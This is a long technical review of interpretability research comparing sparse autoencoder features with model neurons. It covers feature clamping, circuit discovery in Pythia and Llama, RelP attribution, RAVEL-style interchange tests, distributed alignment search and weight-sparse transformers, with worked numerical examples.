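*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, by training SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer's residual stream. In a random sample of features from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier MLP block. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, also described 100 random features more accurately than it described 100 random neurons.

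The most famous results came from clamping, which means holding a feature at a fixed strength while the model runs. The table gives each strength as a multiple of the highest value the feature reached in the data.

| Feature | Clamped to | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | A conversation with the model | The model identifies itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | A conversation with the model | The model mentions a bridge when it otherwise would not |
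| Code error | 3 | Correct code | The model invents an error message |
| Code error | −5 | Code with a bug | The model gives the output that the code would have without the bug |
| Addition | 5 | A function that multiplies 1 by 2 | The model answers 3 and explains that the function adds |

The researchers examined the code-error feature especially carefully. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. They interpreted it as a code-error feature from the input alone, and clamping it in either direction then changed the output as expected from that interpretation. This supports premise 4, at least for this feature.

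But the support is limited. A feature's strength cannot be negative during normal operation, and by definition it did not exceed 1 on the table's scale in the data. The experiments show that a direction can push the output towards a concept, but not that the model relies on the feature at its usual strength. The examples are also individual outputs from features that the researchers selected, with no score for side effects, so they provide little evidence about whether a feature changes *only* its own concept. They are relevant to premise 5 only because the researchers clamped some features on texts where those features were normally inactive. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for judging whether features faithfully capture the model's computations.

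### A later comparison of features and neurons

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) tested premise 3 more quantitatively by comparing SAE features with neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The "neurons" here are coordinates of the model's hidden state, so this is the easier of the two comparisons.

They began with the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. The overlap (units on all four lists, divided by units on any of them) was about 38% for neurons and 18% for an SAE with 16,000 features. Overlap is a crude measure, because a unit can be active on two concepts at clearly different strengths. They therefore also measured how far apart the distributions of a unit's activity are for different concepts. For k concepts, the separability of a unit is

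D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the separate distributions. D is 0 if the unit behaves identically for all concepts and 1 if the distributions do not overlap. Suppose a unit is on 90% of the time for one concept and 10% of the time for another. The average distribution is 50/50, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each separate distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The divergence is 0.53 and D is 0.73.

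The table gives the average separability of all units.

| Concepts | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 features | SAE, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Features scored higher than neurons on every dataset, and the gap was wider for the larger SAE. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method, which gave a 1 to any unit whose activity all belonged to a single concept. A feature that is almost never active can get this score more easily than a neuron that is always active.

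Fereidouni and colleagues then asked whether better separation makes interventions more precise. They tried to remove one concept at a time and measured the drop in accuracy for that concept minus the average drop for the others. One method set the most active units for the concept to zero. Their own method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), reduces each unit according to how probable the target concept is, given the unit's activity. If that probability is 0.9, the unit keeps a tenth of its strength. Interventions on features were more precise than interventions on neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons with APP, but in only 19 of 40 with zeroing.

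With one of the larger SAEs, zeroing the 30% of features most active for a part of speech lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points for that part of speech and by the same amount for the others. Zeroing neurons in the same way was slightly more selective, lowering accuracy by 71 points for the target part of speech and 59 for the others. Because the edit covered so many features, the result is weak evidence about any single one. But it shows that premise 3 can hold better for features than for neurons without ablation becoming more precise.

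Even the SAE's advantage over neurons with APP depends on the measure. For parts of speech, APP lowered accuracy by 58 points on the target and 28 on the others when applied to this SAE, and by 28 points on the target and 5 on the others when applied to neurons. The SAE does better by the difference between the two drops (30 points against 22, calculated before rounding), but neurons do better by the ratio (about 5 against 2). By ratio, the same SAE is better than neurons on three of the five datasets and worse on two. APP had a much larger overall effect on SAE features than on neurons, so neither measure compares edits of equal strength.

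An SAE that does better on its training objective doesn't necessarily do better on premise 3 either. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2025) tested whether features distinguish the different meanings of a word. It found that SAE designs with a better trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity did not necessarily produce more monosemantic features.

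### Concepts with more than one dimension

Premise 1 assumes that each concept has a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) looks for exceptions. It calls a representation with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would split if they were independent. Dog breeds would split if each had its own direction and only one was active at a time. Points spread around a circle do not split. Their coordinates are not independent, because a point's horizontal position leaves only two possible vertical positions, and both coordinates are non-zero at most points.

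The researchers grouped SAE features with similar decoder directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Some groups formed circles, with the days of the week or the months of the year in calendar order. An SAE's sparsity penalty tends to divide such a circle into many features. Two perpendicular directions can describe every point on a circle of radius 1, but a point halfway between them needs both at a strength of 0.71, which gives a penalty of 1.41λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. A single direction that points straight at it gives a penalty of only λ. Training therefore favours many features around the circle, each of which could be active for one day. A feature for Monday would then be monosemantic but only part of the structure the model uses.

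To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle therefore carried nearly all the information about the starting day that the models used there. GPT-2 also has such circles but answered only 8 prompts correctly, so a clear geometric structure does not guarantee that a model can use it for a given task.

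The researchers also found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation slightly towards the previous day, and "very late" towards the next. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this. In Llama-3.1-8B, they moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps. Activations in later layers changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Adding a clock time to a sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, but steering in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

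This makes the weekday circle a weaker counterexample to premise 1, because seven features would be enough to label seven states. But the directions of those features still overlap. If the days are evenly spaced, neighbouring directions in the plane of the circle are about 51 degrees apart, so adding one unit of Monday's direction also raises the readings for Sunday and Tuesday by 0.62. To change the day cleanly, a researcher has to move the activation from one position to another within the plane, as Engels and colleagues did. The result then supports a claim about the whole group of features.

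It is unclear how often this problem arises. Engels and colleagues found few multi-dimensional representations that they could interpret, and could not tell whether such representations are rare or their method misses most of them. They questioned whether single SAE features are the right units for causal experiments when a concept has several dimensions. Before making a causal claim about one feature, researchers should at least check whether other features with similar directions represent related values, such as different days of the week.

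## Circuits of features and circuits of neurons compared

If later layers use each feature as a unit, a behaviour that depends on a few concepts should depend on only a few features but many more neurons, because superposition spreads each concept over several neurons. Researchers test this by looking for circuits, which are small sets of units, with the connections between them, that account for one behaviour of a model. The first direct comparison clearly favoured features. A later one found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of features, and much of the disagreement comes from which numbers inside the model count as neurons.

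### Building a circuit from features

Marks and colleagues treat their SAEs as part of the model. They keep the error term, so this does not change the output. Every feature at every token position then becomes a node in the model's computation, and so does every error term. A feature that matters at two positions counts as two nodes. They find a circuit in four steps:

1. Run the model on a clean input, such as "The parents", and a patch input, such as "The parent", and save the values of all nodes.
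2. Estimate each node's indirect effect on the output measure m, using integrated gradients, and average it over many pairs of sentences with the same structure.
3. Keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, is larger than a chosen threshold.
4. Estimate the effect of each connection between the remaining nodes, and keep those above a second threshold.

The estimate for a connection from node u to node d is the product of three numbers: the change in u between the two inputs, the rate at which d changes with u, and the rate at which m changes with d. If u also influences d through a node between them, the researchers subtract that indirect effect.

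A lower threshold gives a larger circuit. Since the steps rely on estimates, the researchers then test the circuit with real interventions. They set every node outside it to its average value at that token position and measure how much of the behaviour remains:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m(nothing) is the value of m after ablating all nodes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that m, the log-probability of "is" minus that of "are", averages −2.3 for plural subjects in the full model, −0.1 with everything ablated, and −1.5 with only the circuit intact. The faithfulness is then 1.4/2.2, or about 0.64. It can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out nodes that make the wrong verb more likely.

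A faithful circuit might be only one of several routes to the same answer, so the researchers also ablate the circuit and leave everything else intact. They call this a test of completeness. Its score is the faithfulness of the remainder, ideally 0. If m were −0.4 after this ablation, the score would be 0.3/2.2, or about 0.14.

### Subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M

The main test used four sentence structures. In the simplest, the verb comes right after its subject. In the others, the verb comes inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers…"), after a relative clause, or after a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars…"). Marks and colleagues found a circuit for each structure and tested it on new sentences. They started the faithfulness test at layer 2 because earlier nodes mostly respond to specific words, which may not occur in the new sentences.

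Fewer than 100 nodes in the feature circuits accounted for most of the model's behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. In the completeness test, ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance, even with all error terms left in place, while it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on three of the structures and reported about the same numbers. It used the same model and SAEs, so this confirms the calculation but does not show that the result holds for other models or SAEs.

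Comparing circuits by their number of nodes somewhat favors features, because an error term in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers but counts as one node, while a neuron is a single number. The researchers acknowledged that the two are not comparable and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Some of the behavior that the circuits explain therefore depends on error nodes, which nobody can interpret.

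A circuit small enough for a person to read can also explain much less. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, the researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour. Its features still form an understandable procedure. Some detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. Others detect the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase and help carry the subject's number to the end of it. The circuit shares over 85% of its features with the one for prepositional phrases, which suggests that the model handles the two structures similarly.

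Raters recruited from a group of machine learning researchers found the features clearer than the neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 62 to the features with the largest effects on this task and 30 to the corresponding neurons. The same paper uses the features' clarity in SHIFT, a method for removing unwanted cues from a classifier.

### Hidden units instead of output coordinates

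The neurons in this comparison were coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. None of these sets of coordinates is a privileged basis, meaning one that the architecture favours. The hidden units inside an MLP block do form a privileged basis, because of the nonlinearity.

This difference can greatly change the size of a circuit. Apart from a constant, the output of an MLP block is

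h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …

where hₖ is the value of hidden unit k and wₖ is the fixed vector of its outgoing weights. The formula has the same form as an SAE's decoder, with hidden units in place of features, but it is exact and needs no error term. Suppose that one hidden unit signals a plural subject with a value of 3, and that its outgoing weights are (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The block's output changes by (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5). A circuit of hidden units needs one node to include this signal, and a circuit of output coordinates needs four. In Pythia-70M, where the output has 512 coordinates, it could need hundreds. A circuit of output coordinates could therefore be very large even if the model had a separate hidden unit for every concept.

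In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger open model. For each of the four agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues, they used 300 sentence pairs to find circuits and 40 others to test them. They ranked units by estimated effect, kept the top k, and measured faithfulness and completeness as k grew. For comparison, they built feature circuits from publicly available SAEs with eight times as many features as the activations have coordinates, and allowed these circuits to include error terms.

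With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP output coordinates. Both are circuits of neurons, and feature circuits were still somewhat smaller than the circuits of hidden units. That gap closed when the researchers replaced integrated gradients with another attribution method, RelP. About 200 hidden units then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

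They repeated the comparison with integrated gradients, with ablation to zero as well as to the mean, and on single sentences without a patch input. Hidden units again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs. The same was true of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, where there was also little difference between hidden units and features. For the smaller model, the factor was again about 100, and using an SAE with 16,000 or 65,000 features made no significant difference.

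### How RelP estimates an effect

Like attribution patching, RelP (relevance patching) multiplies the change in a unit by a gradient, but it computes the gradient as if the model were linear around the current input. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its input. The table shows the rules that Arora and colleagues used for Llama.

| Operation | Calculation in the model | Rule for the gradient |
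|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divide the activation by its overall size | Treat the size as a constant |
| SiLU nonlinearity | x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1 | Treat σ(x) as a constant |
| Attention | Add up information from other positions, each with its own weight | Treat the weights as constants |
| Gate in the MLP | Multiply two numbers that both depend on the input | Halve the gradient |

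The second rule gives the exact effect of setting x to zero, but it can be less accurate than the ordinary gradient estimate for other changes. At x = 2, SiLU gives about 1.76, so setting x to zero lowers the result by 1.76. The slope at x = 2 is 1.09, so the gradient estimate is 1.09 × 2 = 2.18. RelP uses σ(2), which is 0.88, in place of the slope and gets the correct 1.76. If x falls from 2 to 1, the true drop is 1.03, and the gradient estimate of 1.09 is closer than RelP's 0.88.

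The halving prevents double counting. If a gate multiplies 2 by 3, and both numbers grow in proportion to the input, multiplying each number by its gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2. These add up to 12, twice the actual product of 6. Without the halving, an effect would double every time it passed through an MLP block.

RelP needs no more runs of the model than attribution patching, so it takes less compute than integrated gradients. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 prompts in which a model must identify who receives an object. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the exact effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on a benchmark where the units are attention heads and whole MLP blocks. On average, it only tied with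 a form of attribution patching, so its advantage may depend on the kind of unit.

The faithfulness test runs the original model and does not use the linear approximation, so a poor estimate can make a circuit larger than necessary but cannot make an unfaithful circuit pass. The attribution method might therefore account for some of the 1,500 neurons in the earlier comparison. RelP improved the neuron circuits of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues in Pythia-70M, but they still reported that about 1,500 neurons were necessary for half the behaviour. This suggests that the choice of coordinates mattered more than the attribution method.

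### From a city to a state capital

Agreement depends on a single grammatical distinction, so Arora and colleagues also studied a task with more steps. They put 50 questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Lindsey and colleagues had studied this task in another model with attribution graphs, which use SAE-like networks called transcoders. A model might answer by first finding the state, Texas, and then its capital, Austin. It might also have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

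For the Dallas question, the researchers used RelP to find 257 hidden units that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens. They chose 23 of these that had meaningful descriptions. A language model had written the descriptions earlier, based on the texts that activate each unit. The researchers sorted the 23 units into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then steered each group by multiplying its values by a number between −4 and 4.

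Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for states, and the changes matched the descriptions. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. This supports the two-step account, because a direct link from Dallas to Austin would give no reason to expect another state's capital. They also scaled one unit from the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value on all 50 questions. On most questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

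These interventions provide better evidence than a circuit's size alone, but the evidence is incomplete. The researchers selected 23 of 257 units partly because their descriptions made sense, and chose the multiplier for each group. They measured the single unit's effect by the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city, so they would not have noticed if it also affected unrelated topics. The descriptions also do not always fit the labels. One of the two units in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, although both can behave like units for Dallas on a question about Dallas.

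### What a small circuit leaves open

Arora and colleagues used different SAEs and models larger than Pythia-70M, so their 200 neurons are not directly comparable with the earlier 1,500. Circuit size can also change as a single model trains. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed agreement through the training of Pythia-1B. To control at least half the behaviour, they needed about 42 hidden units at the subject's position after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000, although the model had learned agreement well by step 2,000. Comparisons within one trained model are more informative, and in those, hidden units and features were about equal.

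This equality applies only to MLP blocks. The circuits of hidden units leave out attention, which has to carry the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. In Pythia-1B, one attention head carries most of this information. Yao and colleagues found that a single direction in the head's 256-dimensional output had essentially the whole effect. They had to search for it using pairs of singular and plural sentences, because it need not line up with any single coordinate. The residual stream also has no privileged basis, so a researcher who wants to know what information it contains, and has no labelled pairs to search with, still has a good reason to use features.

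Short sentences from a template could also make a circuit look better than it is. Yao and colleagues examined this with a circuit of 18 hidden units and that one attention head. Ten of the units act at the subject and are strongly active on plural nouns, and eight act where the model predicts the verb. They chose the circuit using sentences with a prepositional phrase and tested it on other sentences, including natural ones from Wikipedia.

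They measured the circuit's effect in two ways. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when the circuit is set to its average values. In the original template, the preference fell from 3.48 to 0.76, so the necessity is 78%. Sufficiency is the share of the change in preference between a singular and a plural sentence that patching the circuit alone produces. In the same template, patching moved the preference from 3.48 to −2.29. A complete change would have reached −3.48, so the sufficiency is 83%.

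| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (original template) | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The small circuit is therefore not just a product of the template, at least for this behaviour, though it failed when the researchers added an adverb at the end. They selected the units partly by hand and left out the first MLP block, which damages the model generally when ablated. They think that block may build the information about number that the circuit then carries.

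These results don't show that each unit has only one meaning. In the 500-unit circuit that Arora and colleagues found for sentences with a prepositional phrase, the hidden unit with the highest score at the subject's position is negative on English plural subjects and positive on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another important unit is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. The agreement task contains no Spanish or Portuguese, so a circuit with the first unit performs as well as it would if that unit responded only to English plurals. SAE features can't take negative values, so an SAE could at least assign the two signs of such a unit to separate features.

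The tests for feature circuits have the same limitation. They measure only the model's preference between two verb forms, so they can't detect whether a node also changes tense, sentiment or anything else. A small circuit shows that a few units have most of the effect on one behaviour, which helps researchers decide where to intervene. It gives little evidence that those units are selective, which a causal claim about a single concept requires.

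Counting nodes can also understate how much there is to explain. When Arora and colleagues selected connections among the top 1,000 hidden units, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They wrote that reasonably comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Making the model itself sparse

Researchers can train a model whose own units are easier to separate, instead of looking for better units in a finished model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most weights to zero by keeping only the largest entries of every weight matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. Sparsity also gives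 the residual stream preferred coordinates, since rotating them would generally make many of the zero weights nonzero.

The researchers trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss with everything outside the circuit set to its average. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. One hidden unit detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head uses the first unit's output to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's output to the end of the string.

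Another circuit determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. The researchers reasoned that a long list should dilute this average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation predicted behaviour on inputs the researchers had not used to find the circuit, which is stronger evidence than faithfulness on more sentences from the same template.

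Even in these models, only some nodes in the quotation-mark circuit had exactly one meaning across all the training data. Greater sparsity also makes a model less capable at a given size, and the models are very inefficient to train and run. The researchers had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. They had early results with "bridges", which translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, with the sparse model's residual stream in place of the features.

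## Tests that change one attribute and leave another alone

Circuit comparisons count the units that a behaviour depends on, but they don't show what else those units affect. An interchange test checks this by patching the units that are supposed to hold one attribute, such as a city's country, and then asking the model about that attribute and others. SAE features have mostly done no better than neurons on these tests, and both have done worse than directions learned from labelled examples.

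### Patching a city's country

Suppose a researcher believes that certain features encode which country a city is in. To test this, the researcher uses the base prompt "Paris is a city in the country of" and a source prompt, which can be any text that mentions Tokyo. The researcher then replaces the values of those features at "Paris" with their values at "Tokyo". If the features encode the country, the model should now complete the base prompt with "Japan".

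The researcher then makes the same patch in "Paris is in the continent of". The model should still answer "Europe", even though Tokyo is in Asia. If it answers "Asia", the features also encode the continent.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turn the results for many pairs of prompts into two numbers and average them:

cause = share of questions about the target attribute that get the source's answer

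isolation = share of questions about other attributes that keep their original answer

disentangle score = (cause + isolation) / 2

The table gives three examples, for a model that makes no mistakes and for pairs of cities that differ in every attribute. The numbers in the last row are invented.

| Edit | Cause | Isolation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Replace the whole activation | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
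| Patch a fairly good set of features | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |

A score near 0.5 is therefore not evidence of separation. The first two edits score even higher if some pairs of cities share a continent, because some answers are correct by coincidence.

Isolation is related to selectivity, but it counts changed answers instead of shifts in log-odds. It therefore misses side effects too small to change the model's top answer.

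### RAVEL and distributed alignment search

The RAVEL benchmark covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type of entity has four to six attributes, which for cities are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B on entities and prompts for which it usually gave the right answer, including 800 cities.

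For each type of entity, they trained an SAE with 16,384 features on residual stream activations from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. To choose features for an attribute, they trained a sparse linear classifier to predict the attribute from the features, and kept the features with large weights.

They compared these features with several alternatives, including distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns new directions for an attribute instead of choosing from an existing set. It begins with a few random perpendicular directions, which span a subspace of the activation space. It then replaces only the part of the activation that lies in this subspace:

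x′ = x + P(s − x)

Here x is the base activation, s is the source activation, and P projects a vector onto the subspace. For example, if x is (1, 4), s is (3, 2) and the subspace is the first axis, then x′ is (3, 4). Training rotates the directions until this edit makes the model give the source's answer. A multi-task version also trains the edit to leave the other attributes alone, so it optimises both parts of the score.

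The researchers trained a mask to select which neurons (here, residual stream coordinates) to patch. The table gives average scores, as percentages, on entities or prompts that they had not used to find the units.

| Units patched | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Neurons, with a learned mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Neurons, with a multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
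| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The model answered about 95% of the original questions correctly, so an edit that changed nothing would score about 48. The SAE features scored no higher. On new cities, patching them preserved the other answers 82% of the time but produced the intended change only 24% of the time. Country was an exception, where patching produced the intended change 70% of the time but preserved the other answers only 40% of the time. Multi-task DAS produced the intended change 57% of the time on average and preserved the other answers 90% of the time.

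This comparison was somewhat unfair to the SAEs. The researchers trained the neuron masks on the effects of patching, but they used a classifier to select SAE features that predict an attribute, whether or not those features affect the answer. Editing the features also meant replacing the activation with an SAE reconstruction, which deletes the error term. The low score could come from the features, the selection method, or the reconstruction.

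### The same selection method for features and neurons

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed the difference in selection by training a mask for both features and neurons. A mask gives each unit a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of its base value and its source value. Training adjusts these numbers to produce the desired answers and gradually pushes them to 0 or 1, so the final mask patches each unit completely or not at all.

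They tested four public SAEs on 40 cities for which GPT-2 small gave the correct country and continent. One was OpenAI's TopK SAE, one was a standard ReLU SAE, and two were SAEs that Apollo Research had trained "end to end", with a loss that includes the model's output. The table gives the disentangle scores for patching one attribute and preserving the other.

| Units patched | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
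|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| TopK SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| ReLU SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| End-to-end SAE | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| End-to-end SAE, second version | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |
| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |

The best SAE roughly matched the neurons, but the neurons were a weak baseline and may have separated the attributes very little. When the researchers patched the country at layer 1, the neuron mask replaced 89% of the coordinates. The model gave the new country 96% of the time but kept the old continent only 46% of the time. Replacing the whole activation could give a similar result, because the old continent is still correct whenever the two cities are on the same continent.

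The TopK SAE had almost the same pattern, with 95% for country and 51% for continent. Its mask patched about 70% of the features active at the city's name. If one or a few features held the country, the mask should have needed far fewer. DAS changed the country 94% of the time and kept the continent 93% of the time, so the model's activations contain directions that separate these two attributes.

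Reconstruction error may explain some of the difference between SAEs and neurons. At layer 5, passing activations through the TopK SAE without any edit reduced the model's accuracy on the cities to about 90%. But reconstruction accuracy doesn't predict the scores well. At layer 1, the model kept about 1% of its knowledge when one end-to-end SAE reconstructed the activations, yet patching that SAE's features gave the right country 86% of the time.

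### Larger models and other tasks

*MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to larger models. The team used published SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and again trained masks for both features and neurons. Their version of RAVEL covers a city's continent, country and language. Half the questions concern the patched attribute and half concern another, so an intervention that changes nothing again scores about 50 or a little more.

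The table gives the average accuracy across layers, with the accuracy at the best layer in parentheses.

| Model and attribute | SAE features | Neurons | DAS | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 64 (72) | 66 (71) | 75 (85) | 48 (62) |
| Gemma-2, country | 49 (56) | 53 (65) | 57 (67) | 49 (57) |
| Gemma-2, language | 53 (59) | 54 (58) | 62 (70) | 45 (56) |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 64 (72) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) | 53 (62) |
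| Llama-3.1, country | 50 (57) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) | 47 (53) |
| Llama-3.1, language | 55 (57) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 47 (57) |

On average across layers, features were one to four points worse than neurons on every attribute. At the best layer, features were one point better on continent and language in Gemma, and two to nine points worse in all other cases. The neurons here are again residual stream coordinates, so this was the easier comparison for features.

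The benchmark also includes multiple-choice questions, where the task is to separate the position of the correct answer from its letter. Suppose the choices in the base prompt are labelled A to D, and the correct answer in the source prompt is third and is labelled X. Patching the position should make the model answer "C", while patching the letter should make it answer "X". On simple questions about the colours of objects, Gemma-2's features averaged 51% for position and 73% for the letter, compared with 63% and 84% for neurons and 77% and 95% for DAS.

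A lack of data is unlikely to fully explain the gap between features and neurons. This task had only about 100 examples, which might make it hard to train a mask over thousands of features, but the gap was about as large on a set of school science questions with many more examples.

DAS may not be the best possible method either. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components made substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark. Some attributes may therefore have a form that no fixed set of directions can capture, whether the directions come from DAS or an SAE.

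### A measure on which features do better

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, reached the opposite conclusion about features and neurons. They studied factual knowledge in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, and their neurons were MLP hidden units, which makes the comparison harder for features. They ablated highly active units and measured the relative fall in the probability of the correct answer:

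(probability before − probability after) / probability before

The score is the fall as a fraction of the starting value, so a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 scores 0.6. Ablating features of the residual stream scored about 0.85, nearly twice the score for ablating neurons. Ablating a single feature scored about 0.6, around three times the score for a single neuron. Language models could also use descriptions to predict the activity of features far more accurately than they could predict the activity of neurons.

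This measure resembles the cause part of the RAVEL score, but it requires only that the correct answer become less likely, not that a particular other answer replace it. It has no equivalent of RAVEL's isolation part. If a feature represents Paris as a whole, ablating it would make "France" less likely, so the feature would do well on this measure, even though "Europe" and "French" would become less likely too. Features can therefore have larger effects than neurons without separating attributes any better.

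The researchers also left out the error term when they ablated features, so part of the measured fall may come from that.

A second experiment comes closer to testing separation. Chen and colleagues taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, then tried to erase them by setting weights to zero. The table gives approximate results.

| Result after erasure | Feature-based method | Neuron-based method |
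|---|---|---|
| Fails to answer the original question | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Fails to answer a rephrased question | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Still answers unrelated questions | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The last row shows that the feature-based method did much less damage elsewhere. But the neuron-based method deleted all of a hidden unit's outgoing weights, while the feature-based method used features to pick out individual weights to edit. The advantage could come from this finer editing rather than from the features themselves. The test also used unrelated questions, so it doesn't show whether erasing a person's social security number preserves other facts about that person.

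### SAEBench and its audit

SAEBench (2025) is a widely used set of tests, mainly for deciding which SAE designs are better. It includes a version of RAVEL. Mueller and colleagues note that SAEBench evaluates only SAEs, so it can't show whether features are better than neurons or supervised directions.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines six benchmark measures, including RAVEL. An SAE with 65,000 features on Gemma-2 2B scored 0.68 for cause and 0.74 for isolation, which average to a disentangle score of 0.71. When the test was repeated with five random seeds, the disentangle score had a standard deviation of only 0.001. The standard deviations of cause and isolation were almost 0.02, so the two must have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average. The disentangle score is therefore a reliable way to compare SAEs, but a single run measures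 isolation less precisely, and claims about side effects depend on isolation.

Chanin also shuffled the decoder directions of a smaller SAE, so that each feature was still active on the same texts but added the wrong direction. The table compares scores before and after the shuffle.

| Measure | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting concepts from five features | 0.858 | 0.857 |
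| Predicting activity from descriptions | 0.790 | 0.790 |
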